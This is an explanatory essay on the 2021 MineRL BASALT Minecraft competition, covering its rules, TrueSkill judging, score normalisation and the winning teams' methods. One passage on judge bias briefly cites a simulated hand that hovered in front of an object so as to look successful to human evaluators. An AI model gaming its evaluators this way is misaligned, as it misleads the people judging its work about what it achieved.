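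The rules also limited training for all four tasks together to four days on hardware that the organisers specified and ten hours of live human feedback, meaning feedback that people give while training is running. Teams could divide both allowances among the tasks as they wished. The proposal had suggested roughly 100 dollars of computation and five hours of feedback for each task, so the final rules halved the total amount of feedback. According to Shah and colleagues, the limits were meant to keep retraining the best entries affordable for the organisers, give teams with little money a chance, and reward methods that use people's time efficiently.

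A team that used live feedback also had to make its method usable by remote contractors, whom the organisers would hire. The training program needed an interface in English. Contractors would have at most 30 minutes of training, and AIcrowd capped the written instructions at ten pages. The program had to cope with network delays and might wait several hours for a contractor to become available, but this waiting did not count towards the four days.

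These conditions suited some types of feedback better than others. A contractor can compare two videos over a slow connection, but AIcrowd warned that contractors might find it particularly hard to play Minecraft well over one. The conditions would have been worst for a method in which an expert takes over the controls whenever the agent goes wrong.

### Retraining the best entries

The organisers tested the trained agents that teams submitted, and examined the training code only for entries that were in the running for a prize. They first read this code to look for violations, then ran the training again within the same limits and checked that the new agent behaved like the submitted one.

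The submitted agents' scores decided the winners, and the retrained agents served only to expose cheating. A team might train its agent for a month, or with data from inside the simulator, and then submit code that appeared to follow the rules and claim that it had produced the agent. Reading the code would not reveal the cheating, but running it would produce a weaker agent. The organisers would then contact the team and disqualify it if its appeal failed.

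In their retrospective, Shah and colleagues report that the retrained agents behaved similarly to the originals and that they disqualified nobody at this stage. The check was simpler than planned because none of the top teams had used live human feedback. The rules about interfaces, instructions and remote contractors therefore did not affect who won prizes.

Retraining cannot catch every violation. Shah pointed out in the online discussion that a team could use simulator data to find good settings for its learning algorithm and then write only those settings into its code. The retrained agent would match the submitted one, and nothing in the code would show how the team had found the settings. He thought this would be difficult and not worth the effort, even for someone willing to cheat. Nobody would retrain the agents from later research papers that used the tasks as a benchmark, and he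 was content to rely on researchers' honesty, as the rest of science does.

The rules also required teams to publish their code at the end, so that others could reproduce the results.

### Prizes and funding

First place paid 5,000 dollars, second 3,000 and third 2,000. Two more prizes of 500 dollars went to the most human-like agent and the most creative research. Another 1,000 dollars went to people who helped other participants or compared videos for the public leaderboard.

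Open Philanthropy, Microsoft, AI Journal, OpenAI and Google paid for the contest. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) records a 70,000-dollar grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in July 2021 under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The organisers offered 500 dollars for computing to participants who said they lacked the resources to take part. They approved 26 of 27 applications. If each successful applicant received the full amount, the total was 13,000 dollars, slightly more than all the prizes together.

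## How human judges and skill ratings scored the agents

To compare two agents at making waterfalls, the organisers ran both in a world generated from the same seed, so that both started at the same spot. A contractor then read the task description, watched the two videos, and decided whether the left player did better, the right player did, or they drew. The organisers called this a match. The shared seed matters because an agent that starts beside a cliff has a much easier job than one that starts at the bottom of a valley.

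In their proposal, Shah and colleagues planned to show each judge example videos first, with an indication of how good they were, so that the judges would start with similar standards. The judges would also answer questions about specific features of each attempt, so that entrants could learn why an agent had scored badly. The organisers admitted that these answers would explain only part of a score, because judges might also react to things the questions didn't cover.

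The organisers used the same procedure to award the prize for the most human-like agent, but asked people to compare how human the agents' behaviour looked instead of how well they did the task.

### Why the judges compared agents instead of grading them

The judges compared videos in pairs instead of giving each one a mark out of ten. *BEDD* argues that such marks are hard to assign when an agent completes only part of a task. For example, one agent might wander about and never pour any water, another might empty its bucket on flat ground, and a third might make a fine waterfall but walk off without taking a picture. A judge giving marks would have to decide whether the third attempt is worth four or seven, apply the same standard to hundreds of other videos, and agree with the other judges. It is much easier to say that the third attempt was better than the second.

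Comparisons also help to separate bad agents from very bad ones, even when both might have received one out of ten. One judge quoted in *BEDD* wrote that the left player could not even climb the side of a mountain, while the right player didn't finish either but at least knew how to move around.

However, a judge comparing two agents must watch two videos to give one of three answers, and the answer doesn't show how large the difference was or whether either agent did the task. Scoring each agent separately can also work if the scale has fixed reference points. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* describes a scale that the organisers themselves used for the provisional leaderboard of the second contest, where 1 meant a random agent, 2 the baseline and 5 human level. They graded one recording per task to get a rough ordering, and did not use the grades in the final evaluation.

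Milani and colleagues also list the lack of uncertainty estimates as a disadvantage of assessing agents one at a time. This is less convincing, because if several judges grade several videos of the same agent, the spread of the marks gives a standard error for the average. The better argument against marks is that judges use the scale differently.

### How TrueSkill turns verdicts into ratings

The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, because counting wins would favour agents that happened to meet weak opponents. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel developed TrueSkill at Microsoft to match players of similar skill in online Xbox games, and their paper *TrueSkill* describes it as a Bayesian rating system. In BASALT the agents are the players, and a judge decides which one won. The organisers computed separate ratings for each task, since an agent that finds caves well may build houses badly.

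TrueSkill represents the estimate of an agent's skill as a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean m is the most likely value and whose standard deviation s is the uncertainty. In any one match, the agent's performance p equals its skill plus random noise with standard deviation β. (This β is unrelated to the β in the formula for reward models.) In BASALT, the noise has to account for luck with the landscape, randomness in the agent's choices, and inconsistency among the judges.

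Agent 1 wins if its performance exceeds agent 2's by more than a draw margin ε. If the two performances differ by ε or less, the match is a draw. The margin follows from how often two equally skilled players should draw:

draw probability = 2Φ(ε / (√2 β)) − 1

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A higher draw probability means a wider margin.

After each match, TrueSkill updates both ratings. Let c be the standard deviation of the difference in performance, including the uncertainty about both skills:

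c² = 2β² + s₁² + s₂²

If agent 1 wins, the new means and deviations are

m₁ → m₁ + (s₁²/c) V

m₂ → m₂ − (s₂²/c) V

s² → s² (1 − (s²/c²) W), for each agent

The sizes of V and W depend on how surprising the result was. They are V = φ(u)/Φ(u) and W = V(V + u), where u = (m₁ − m₂ − ε)/c and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. V is close to zero when a strong favourite wins, so the ratings change little, and it is large when the favourite loses. The factor s²/c makes an uncertain rating move further than one already based on many matches.

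A draw pulls the two means towards each other and usually narrows both deviations. If the means were already equal, they stay where they are. V is then zero, and with e = ε/c,

W = 2eφ(e) / (2Φ(e) − 1)

These updates are approximate because the exact distribution after a match is not quite normal. TrueSkill replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

### A worked example

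Heungsub Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), a Python package that implements the system, gives every new player a mean skill of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or about 8.33. By default, β is about 4.17 and the draw probability is 10 percent, which together give a draw margin of about 0.74. For two new agents, c is about 13.18.

If agent 1 wins, u is −0.056, V is 0.834 and W is 0.649. Agent 1's mean rises by 4.40 points to 29.40, and agent 2's falls by the same amount to 20.60. Both standard deviations drop to 7.17. The ratings now imply a 77 percent chance that agent 1 would perform better in a rematch.

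If the match is a draw, both means stay at 25 and both deviations fall to about 6.46. A draw reduces the uncertainty more than a win does because, with a margin of 0.74, it implies that the two performances were almost equal, while a win implies only that one was ahead by some unknown amount.

These numbers come from the package's defaults, and BASALT may have used other settings. The default draw probability of 10 percent matters most, because BASALT's judges called draws far more often than that. Lee advises users to set it to the draw rate in their own game. At 80 percent, the margin widens to about 7.55. A win between two new agents then moves each mean by 6.3 points instead of 4.4, and a draw reduces the deviations only to 6.68. If the judges call most matches draws and the setting stays at 10 percent, TrueSkill overestimates how similar two agents are after a draw and underestimates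 how much they differ after a win.

The package also widens each deviation slightly before every match, because human players improve or get out of practice. The submitted BASALT agents did not learn between matches, so their ratings did not need this adjustment.

The organisers planned to pick the matches that would add the most information. These are matches between agents with similar or uncertain ratings, because their results are harder to predict. This saves judges' time but also raises the share of draws, because more matches are between agents that are hard to tell apart.

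### TrueSkill or Elo

Elo, the better-known alternative from chess, keeps one rating per player and moves points from the loser to the winner. The number of points moved is a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected results, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If K is 24, a win between equally rated players moves 12 points, and a draw moves none.

Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill mainly because it can process matches among more than two players and estimates the uncertainty of each rating.

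The advantage in larger matches had no effect on BASALT's results, because the judges always compared two videos. Milani and colleagues suggest that judging more agents at once might save money. Elo can also handle larger matches if each is treated as a set of duels and the rating changes are averaged, as Herbrich and colleagues did in their own tests.

The claim that Elo does not measure uncertainty is correct for the traditional update but not for the model behind it. Herbrich and colleagues note that most current versions of Elo correspond to the Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used to train reward models. Software can fit this model to all the comparisons at once and calculate how uncertain each rating is. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a package for ranking AI models from people's votes, does this and reports confidence intervals. Fitting all the comparisons at once also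 prevents the order of the matches from affecting the result, which is useful for a contest whose agents never change.

Milani and colleagues add that TrueSkill adjusts faster for new agents. Herbrich and colleagues have some evidence that its treatment of uncertainty helps. They compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of matches from a test version of the video game Halo 2. In one-on-one games, the error rates for predicting the winner were nearly the same, at 33.2 percent for Elo and 32.4 percent for TrueSkill. They then tested each system on the games that the other rated as most evenly matched. Elo's error rate was 40.6 percent and TrueSkill's was 30.8 percent, so TrueSkill was better at identifying close matches.

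TrueSkill also models draws explicitly, which gave BASALT another reason to choose it that Milani and colleagues leave out of their comparison. When two new agents draw under Elo, their ratings stay the same and nothing records that the match provided any information. TrueSkill also leaves their mean ratings unchanged, but it reduces the uncertainty around them. In a contest with many draws, this is probably more useful than the ability to rate matches of three or four agents.

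### Combining the four tasks

To choose winners, the organisers had to turn four ratings per team into one score. They first planned to subtract the average rating on each task and divide by the standard deviation across the agents, then average the four results. This stops a task with widely spread ratings from deciding the whole contest. But if all the agents behave nearly the same on a task, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones. Shah and colleagues therefore required the divisor to be at least 1:

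normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

In this formula, x is the agent's mean TrueSkill rating on a task, μ is the average of the group's ratings, and σ is the spread of those ratings, not the uncertainty that TrueSkill reports for an individual agent.

A hypothetical contest with four agents and two tasks shows why the floor matters. The agents differ clearly at finding caves, but none can build a house.

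| Agent | Cave rating | House rating | Average score without the floor | Average score with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 24.9 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| B | 26 | 25.3 | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| C | 24 | 24.9 | −0.51 | −0.27 |
| D | 22 | 24.9 | −0.96 | −0.72 |

σ is 2.24 on the cave task, so the floor changes nothing there, but it is only 0.17 on the house task. Without the floor, B's lead over the others on houses grows from 0.4 points to 2.3, and B wins the contest easily. With the floor, the lead stays at 0.4 and A wins because of its cave score. If each rating has an uncertainty of about 0.7, as was typical in 2021, a lead of 0.4 could easily be noise.

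Because of the floor, a task on which everyone fails hardly counts. In the 2021 house task, all the normalised scores lay within about 0.3 of each other, so the task that the organisers had meant to be the hardest had almost no influence on who won. That seems fair if the differences were noise, but a team that had made a small, real advance in house building would have gained little from it. A floor of 1 is sensible when ratings start at 25, but it would have no effect on a scale a hundred times larger.

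### How the judging went in 2021

The organisers collected thousands of comparisons, until the ranking looked reasonably stable. TrueSkill's uncertainty for an individual agent was still typically about 0.7 points. Milani and colleagues describe the judges as a small pool of hired contractors, and Shah and colleagues thank eight people for the comparisons.

According to Milani and colleagues, the judges called a draw in 80 percent of matches. (They cite the 2021 retrospective for this number, but it does not appear there.) The final table had eleven agents, including the baseline, which makes 55 pairs per task and 220 pairs across the four tasks. If the judges made 3,000 comparisons, each pair had fewer than 14 on average, and fewer than three of those had a winner. TrueSkill can combine results across opponents, so each agent's rating drew on more evidence than the few decisive matches in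 any one pair. Still, the judges spent much of their time comparing agents that performed about equally badly.

The judges may also have chosen "draw" too readily, since it is the easy answer when two long videos both end in failure. The draw rate was much lower in 2022, when crowd workers replaced the contractors and had to justify their answers in writing. But the agents had also improved, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the judges.

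Human judging was slow and expensive. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues estimated that it would cost about 100 dollars per submission, or 5,000 dollars for 50, so they planned to pay contractors only at the end of the contest. They allowed two weeks after the October deadline to calculate the scores and two more to check the top entries. The organisers announced the winners only about a week before the December workshop, even though they received fewer entries than expected and retraining was simpler than planned. Shah and colleagues recommended allowing three months in future.

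### The public leaderboard

To give teams some feedback before the deadline, the organisers set up a public leaderboard where anyone could compare two agents. The proposal would have required entrants to judge other teams' agents with each submission after their first, which would take an hour or two for a full set of four agents. AIcrowd also ran a lottery with five $100 prizes, and each comparison counted as a ticket.

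Competitors could judge each other's agents in the public ranking, so AIcrowd planned to use it only to choose 50 agents for the second phase. Paid contractors from outside the contest would then compare those agents, and entrants were not allowed to judge. AIcrowd said this was to prevent sabotage and reduce noise.

The public leaderboard never received enough comparisons to be reliable, and Shah and colleagues report that the final ranking was completely different. A team that used its public rank to choose between versions of its agent may well have chosen the wrong one. The organisers listed the unreliable leaderboard among the likely reasons for low participation and recommended that future contests either make it accurate or remove it. The following year's grades of 1 to 5 were an easier substitute, since one organiser could grade a recording without waiting for volunteers.

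### What the scores can and cannot support

A TrueSkill rating has meaning only within the group of agents that the judges compared. If the five worst agents had never entered, the average rating would be higher, so the normalised scores of the remaining agents would fall even though they behaved the same. An agent that scores 0.6 in one year can therefore be worse than one that scores 0.1 in another. Shah and colleagues concede this and warn against comparing scores between contests. A partial solution is to include the same reference players, such as a skilled human and a random agent, in every pool.

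The skill ratings compare agents only with each other, so first place doesn't imply that an agent can do the task. If none of ten agents ever finds a cave, the winner may be the one that walks around most sensibly. Someone still has to watch the videos or ask the judges directly what each agent achieved.

The scores are also not exactly repeatable, because different people can't be made to judge the same videos identically. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues therefore gave up on replicability, which means getting identical numbers from a second evaluation. They expected reproducibility, which means getting similar results, and planned to achieve it with the example videos and a large number of matches.

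Shah and colleagues, who organised the 2021 competition, saw a large gap between the top three teams and everyone else, but thought a second evaluation could plausibly put those three in a different order. A rough calculation supports this. If each of a team's four ratings has an independent uncertainty of 0.7, the uncertainty of its average score is at most 0.35, and smaller the further the divisors exceed 1. First and third place were only 0.12 apart, a difference worth $3,000 in prize money.

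Judges can also be consistently wrong. They may give too much weight to things that are easy to see, such as smooth movement or a tall waterfall, and miss a broken fence early in a twelve-minute video. More matches reduce random errors but not a bias that the judges share. Shah and colleagues argued in the proposal that this was not a major problem for the contest, because entrants should build agents for the judges they would face, whatever the organisers cared about. They accepted that in real applications someone would have to check that the judgments matched real-world value.

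This reply works for awarding prizes, since the same judges scored everyone, but it is weaker as a defence of the benchmark, which was supposed to measure whether agents do what people want. Under the contest's rules, an agent that only looks successful, like the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object, would deserve its score. The reply also depends on entrants being able to learn the judges' preferences from the public leaderboard, which in 2021 had too few comparisons to be much help.

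## The 2021 entries and results

Roughly 300 people registered for BASALT in 2021, though Milani and colleagues later counted 358 people in 37 teams. Ten teams entered an agent for all four tasks. MineRL Diamond, the sister contest with a reward function, had about 450 participants and received 1,190 submissions, compared with 271 for BASALT. Each BASALT submission covered only one task, so the 271 made up at most 67 complete sets of four agents.

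These numbers suggest that many people were interested but few managed to produce a full entry. Shah and colleagues had advertised the contest widely, including on Twitter and the forum Hacker News. They suspected that having four separate tasks made the submission system too awkward, and some people told them that the contest's web page was confusing. Even the supposedly easy cave task was hard, which slowed experiments. Entrants also had no reward function or reliable leaderboard they could use to check whether a change had helped. Only about five teams used a method of their own instead of modifying or extending the baseline.

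### The final scores

The table gives the normalised scores of the three winners and the baseline. A score of zero is the average of all eleven agents, and the last column leaves out the waterfall task.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average | Average without the waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| Obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
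| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks together, it was slightly below average and would have come fourth. Every other agent scored between −0.76 and 0.21 on the waterfall task. KAIROS scored close to the maximum, which is about 3 when scores are normalised this way across eleven agents.

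The organisers thought that a second evaluation might reorder the top three. Their original scoring formula, which lacked the floor of 1, would also have changed the order. Judging by the published scores, the floor made a large difference on every task except the waterfall. Without it, Obsidian's average rises to about 1.3 and KAIROS falls to fourth place with about 0.5. Part of Obsidian's gain comes from tiny differences on the house task, but if that task were also left out, Obsidian would still have come first, and KAIROS would have come third.

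Milani and colleagues report that ten teams beat the baseline in 2021. The published table shows only seven above it, three of them by 0.11 or less, which is well within the noise.

### KAIROS: a classifier, a map and a script

The four members of KAIROS came from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Goecks and colleagues report that behavioural cloning alone produced poor agents because there were too few recordings. They also tried GAIL, but it was not feasible with image inputs and four days of computation. They therefore broke each task into steps. The agent learned to walk around from the recordings, and the team wrote programs for the steps it could not learn.

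To decide when to start each step, the agent had to recognise what was on the screen. The team labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations by hand and used them to train an image classifier. Twelve of the 13 labels described something relevant to the tasks, such as "inside cave", "at the top" (standing on a mountain and looking at a cliff), "has open space" (a flat area of about six by six blocks) and "animals inside pen". A frame could have several of these. The remaining label, "none", applied to 54 percent of the frames.

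Only 1.3 percent of the labels were "inside cave", and 0.8 percent were "animals inside pen". A classifier trained on this data could do fairly well by always predicting "none". The team therefore sampled training examples with a weight of one minus their label's share of the data, which is 0.46 for "none" and 0.99 for "inside cave".

The agent also needed to know where it was, and the interface gave no coordinates. KAIROS estimated its position from its own actions. A player walks at about 4.317 metres per second, and a Minecraft block is one metre wide. At 20 steps per second, each step forward moves the player 0.216 blocks. The program added these movements up:

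x → x + 0.05 V cos θ

y → y + 0.05 V sin θ

Here V is the speed, which rises to 5.612 when the agent sprints and 7.127 when it sprints and jumps. The heading θ is the sum of the horizontal camera turns so far. The program also marked on this map where the classifier detected animals, water, caves and open ground.

The estimate assumes flat ground and no obstacles. If the agent pushes against a wall for five seconds, its position on the map moves about 22 blocks even though the agent stays still in the game. The team could not reliably detect when this happened, so the map drifted.

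KAIROS used behavioural cloning to train a separate walking policy for each task, after removing every action except movement from the recordings. Walking suits this method because the demonstrators spend most of their time on it. A handwritten program called a state machine controlled the rest, carrying out one step at a time and moving on when a condition was met.

On the waterfall task, the cloned policy first walked the agent through the mountains. When the classifier output "at the top", the script took over and placed extra blocks so that the water would fall from higher up. It then made the agent look down, select the bucket and pour. The agent walked forward, away from the water, then turned around and threw the snowball. Whenever the classifier detected that the agent was swimming, another script tried to get it out of the water.

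This design avoids two of the baseline's problems. The script poured water every time it reached that step, even though pouring is rare in the recordings. It also took the picture only after pouring, so the agent didn't need to remember whether it had already poured. Instead of building in a measure of beauty, the team decided in advance that a tall waterfall seen from some distance would look good, and the judges evidently agreed.

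The scripts for the other tasks relied more on luck. When the classifier reported open space, the agent built a pen or a house by repeating a person's key presses from one of the recordings. This works only if the ground is similar to that in the recording. It presumably also produces the same house in every village, although the task asks for the local style. After building the pen, the agent walked to the nearest animals on its map, held out food and tried to lead them back. Any drift in the map could make it miss the pen. In the cave task, the agent threw the snowball when the classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave. The judges rated the result about the same as the baseline.

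### How much did KAIROS gain from learning?

Goecks and colleagues ran their own evaluation to see which parts of their system mattered. They compared their entry, the hybrid agent, with a purely cloned agent, an "engineered" agent and the human demonstrations. Seven people made 268 comparisons between 160 videos. For each pair, they said which player did the task better, which was faster and which behaved more like a human. They could also answer "none", which counted as a draw.

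The label "engineered" is misleading, because this agent kept the classifier that the team had trained on the labelled frames. It moved at random instead of using the cloned navigation policy, so the comparison measures what the cloned navigation added. Every agent in the comparison used some learning.

The next table shows the TrueSkill ratings for doing the task best, with the uncertainties.

| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
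|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 ± 1.3 | 24.3 ± 1.2 | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 32.9 ± 1.5 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 23.2 ± 1.6 | 26.5 ± 1.4 | 24.4 ± 1.6 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 ± 1.9 | 23.6 ± 1.4 | 26.5 ± 1.5 | 33.9 ± 1.7 |
| House | 19.8 ± 1.9 | 25.8 ± 1.7 | 23.8 ± 1.6 | 39.1 ± 2.5 |
| Average | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The hybrid agent scored clearly higher than the cloned one, leading by 5.2 points with an uncertainty of about 1.2 if the errors on the four tasks are independent. Its lead over the engineered agent was 1.3 points with an uncertainty of about 1.0, so the evidence that cloned navigation was better than random movement is weak. Random movement did better on the house task, though that difference could also easily be noise.

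On the waterfall task, judges preferred the hybrid agent to the human player 70 percent of the time and thought it was faster 90 percent of the time. Each pair of players met only about 11 times per task, so 70 percent is about eight wins. Goecks and colleagues point out that the human players were not always able or willing to do the task as described, and that they took longer to find a good spot. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent's script made better waterfalls than a person who was trying hard. People did far better than the agent on the other three tasks.

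KAIROS also won the contest's prize for the most human-like agent. Surprisingly, the cloned agent, which learned everything from people, was rated the least human-like of the three agents compared. It averaged 20.1, against 26.0 for the engineered agent, 26.9 for the hybrid and 36.4 for real people. The team's explanation is that the cloned agent had no script for escaping from water and other obstacles, and a player who stays stuck for minutes doesn't look human even if each movement is natural.

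On the house-building task, KAIROS's evaluators rated the hybrid agent four points higher than the cloned one, but the contest's judges saw almost no difference between KAIROS and the baseline. One possible reason for the difference is that the contest's judges called most matches draws, while KAIROS's evaluators gave the agent some credit for an unfinished or misplaced house.

### Obsidian: one function for the reward and the policy

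Divyansh Garg and Edmund Mills entered as Obsidian and used no labels beyond the recordings. Their method, IQ-Learn, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Methods such as GAIL train a policy and a discriminator against each other, which is often unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) replaced the two with a single function, Q.

Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. Rewards that come later count for less, by a factor γ per step. In the "soft" version that IQ-Learn uses, the total also includes a bonus for varied behaviour. The policy follows directly from Q, because actions with higher values are more likely:

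probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The logarithm of the same sum gives the value of the situation as a whole:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b))

The reward follows from Q as well. If an action is worth Q(s, a) in total, and the situation s′ that comes next is worth V(s′), then the difference is what the action itself earned:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

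If the next situation is uncertain, V(s′) is an average over the possibilities. Suppose an agent at a cliff can pour water, with a Q of 5, or walk on, with a Q of 4. It pours with probability 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6), or 73 percent. If γ is 0.99 and the next situation is worth 4.5 after pouring and 5.0 after walking on, the reward for pouring is 5 − 0.99 × 4.5, or about 0.55, and the reward for walking on is 4 − 0.99 × 5.0, or −0.95. These rewards follow from the Q values, so no one had to specify them.

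Training looks for the Q that maximises

J(Q) = E[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first average is over the steps in the demonstrations. The expression inside φ is the reward for what the demonstrator did, so this term pushes those rewards up. In the version that Garg and colleagues used for Atari games, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where α is a positive constant. This φ peaks when a reward reaches 2α, which keeps the rewards from increasing without limit.

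The second average is over starting situations s₀. V(s₀) is the total reward, including the bonus, that the best policy could get from the start under the current rewards. This term prevents training from just raising Q for every action, so training favours rewards under which the demonstrations score well and no other behaviour scores much better.

Obsidian used the online version, in which the agent also plays the game during training. This version replaces the second term with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over a mixture of recorded steps and the agent's own steps. This lowers the value of situations the agent reaches on its own, unless the demonstrations support them. A cloned policy gets no such correction when it drifts away from the recordings.

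Garg and colleagues prove that J has a single maximum when Q can be any function, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find it. Still, the method did very well in their experiments. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid robot, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, the correlation between the inferred rewards and the true ones was 0.99. BASALT's organisers distrusted benchmarks like these because the goal is easy to guess from the environment. Obsidian's result in Minecraft is better evidence that the method can work when the goal is harder to guess.

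For Minecraft, Garg and Mills added an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of earlier steps. AIcrowd had suggested this kind of memory for the waterfall task. The LSTM let the agent learn to swim, which requires repeating the same action over many steps. The agent also learned to stay near its waterfall and end the task there instead of wandering off. Shah and colleagues say this often decided whether an attempt succeeded.

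The team used the same method for all four tasks, changing only the available actions, the encoding of item counts, the training time and a few settings such as network size. It removed players' idle moments from the recordings and randomly shifted the images sideways to vary the training data. The one handwritten rule about behaviour let the agent end an attempt only if the policy gave that action a high enough probability, because the agent otherwise tended to stop too early.

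The agent's mistakes suggest that its memory was still too short. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Learning to Imitate*, it was good at finding caves and making waterfalls. It built decent pens but often failed to enclose the animals, and it tended to abandon a half-built house and start another. Stanford HAI's *Training Smarter Bots for the Real World* (2022) adds that it once stacked fences into a skyscraper and once penned up a villager instead of an animal.

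Stanford AI Lab also says that IQ-Learn won first place in the contest. The code page for *IQ-Learn* is more precise, listing Obsidian as first among entries that used only recorded demonstrations and second overall.

### NotYourRL: a reward model that didn't help

NotYourRL, a team of five, was the only one of the top three to try learning from comparisons. It planned to combine deep Q-learning from demonstrations with a learned reward model. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations also trains a Q-function, but from rewards received at each step. It stores the demonstrations with the agent's own experience and can give them priority during training. Because Minecraft supplied no rewards, the reward model would provide them after learning from comparisons between short clips, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues.

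The team ran out of time to ask people for comparisons, so a program generated them using three rules. It always ranked clips from human demonstrations above clips from the agent, and clips from the agent above clips from a policy that acted at random. It also ranked later clips above earlier ones, on the assumption that players get most of the reward towards the end of an attempt.

The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team instead submitted the network it had trained by imitation alone. The organisers still gave NotYourRL the prize for the most creative research.

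A network could reach high accuracy here without learning what a waterfall or a fence is, because a person usually moves the camera smoothly and walks with a purpose, while a random policy moves jerkily. An agent trained on such a reward may learn to walk smoothly and still never pour any water. The team similarly suspected that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task.

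The accuracy figure is also an average over easy and hard comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten pairs contain a human clip and an agent clip, and the model gets 88 percent of them right. If it can only guess on the remaining pairs, which contain two agent clips, its overall accuracy is still 84 percent. But the model would be useless for training the agent, because an agent improves by finding out which of its own attempts was better.

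The labels could also be wrong. The program labeled the last minute of an attempt as better than the first, even when the attempt failed and the last minute was no better. It also ranked any human clip above any agent clip, even if the agent had done something well and the human player was standing still. The team had planned to learn what people wanted, but because human clips always won, the labels mostly trained the reward model to tell the demonstrator from the agent, much like GAIL's discriminator.

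Alternatively, the reward model may have been fine and the reinforcement learning may have failed, since four days of computation is not much for four tasks of this kind. The team's report doesn't show which explanation is correct. Shah and colleagues thought real human comparisons would most likely have made the reward model more useful, but nobody tested that in 2021.

The network that NotYourRL did submit had the best score on the animal pen, at 1.59. Like the baseline, it learned only by imitating the recordings, but the team had simplified the actions. They removed sneaking and sprinting, ruled out combinations such as walking forward and backward at once, and allowed only one choice from each group of related actions. The team did not test how much this simplification contributed to the score, but it may have mattered more than the ambitious part of the plan.

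### What no team achieved

Shah and colleagues report little progress on the house task. All eleven agents scored between −0.12 and 0.18, so the judges could hardly distinguish the best agent from the baseline.

On the cave task, the best agents clearly beat the baseline but succeeded far less often than people. In KAIROS's comparison, its own agent was rated 25.1 and human players 32.9. When KAIROS's evaluators compared the cloned and engineered agents on this task, they answered "none" in 44 percent of cases.

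None of the top teams used live human feedback. Stanford HAI says that many of Obsidian's competitors did use feedback during play, which doesn't fit the organisers' account of the leading entries. The KAIROS team labelled images before training, and the other two winning entries learned from the recordings. This was a narrow range of feedback for a contest about learning from human feedback, so the results provide some evidence about demonstrations and image labels but almost none about comparisons or corrections.

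The organisers were pleased that the three winners used very different methods and that each did well on a different task. They took this as a sign that the tasks required different abilities. KAIROS's advantage in the waterfall task is real, but the other winners' advantages are less certain, because Obsidian led the team mina by only 0.27 in the cave task, with an uncertainty of about 0.7 for each agent.

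### A first test of the prediction about handwritten rules

In the online discussion of *BASALT*, Shah predicted that handwritten rules would not be enough for these tasks unless someone put a very large amount of work into them. The agent that won a few months later was partly scripted.

The waterfall result counts against the prediction. A commenter had named this task as one that a person might solve without machine learning. In KAIROS's comparison, an agent that wandered at random and then followed the script was rated eight points above the cloned agent. The baseline had failed to learn the scripted steps of choosing the bucket, pouring and stepping back.

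But the script depended on a learned classifier to recognise that the agent was on top of a mountain before it could pour, and the team needed tens of thousands of labelled images for that. None of the three winning teams entered an agent that used handwritten rules alone, so the strict form of the prediction remained untested. KAIROS showed that a script can choose what to do next if a learned system identifies what is on the screen.

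The prediction was more accurate on the remaining tasks. KAIROS's scripts were about as good as the baseline at caves and houses and only slightly better at pens, while Obsidian and NotYourRL did much better at caves and pens by imitation. The low scores on the house task don't favour either scripting or learning, because the learned agents failed there too.

The organisers had also expected reward functions to be hard to write. None of the three winning entries used a handwritten one. NotYourRL's rules for labelling clips came closest, since they were a short handwritten description of which behaviour is better. A network learned the rules well, but the agent still didn't improve. This slightly supports the organisers' view, though the team wrote the rules in a hurry.

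It is harder to establish how much work the scripts took. Stanford HAI reports that KAIROS spent about five months coding its knowledge of the tasks, compared with three weeks for Obsidian. The contest opened only 100 days before the deadline, so either the five months include work done before the launch or after the deadline, or the figure is wrong. The three weeks exclude the development of IQ-Learn, which Garg had begun months earlier. Labelling KAIROS's 81,888 frames would alone take almost 23 hours at one frame per second.

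Scoring four tasks together encouraged general methods less than the organisers had hoped. KAIROS shared its classifier and map across the tasks but wrote a different script for each one, and a single very good script was enough to win. For a fifth task, KAIROS would have needed another script and perhaps new labels, whereas Obsidian could have trained the same method on new recordings. In 2022 KAIROS entered a very different system, which learned from demonstrations and live human comparisons.

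## The 2022 entries, built on a pretrained Minecraft model

In 2021, each team had to teach its agent to walk around before it could attempt a task. For the second contest, in 2022, the organisers gave every team a neural network that could already play Minecraft, which OpenAI had trained on 70,000 hours of online video. The theme became fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on a smaller amount of data for a narrower job.

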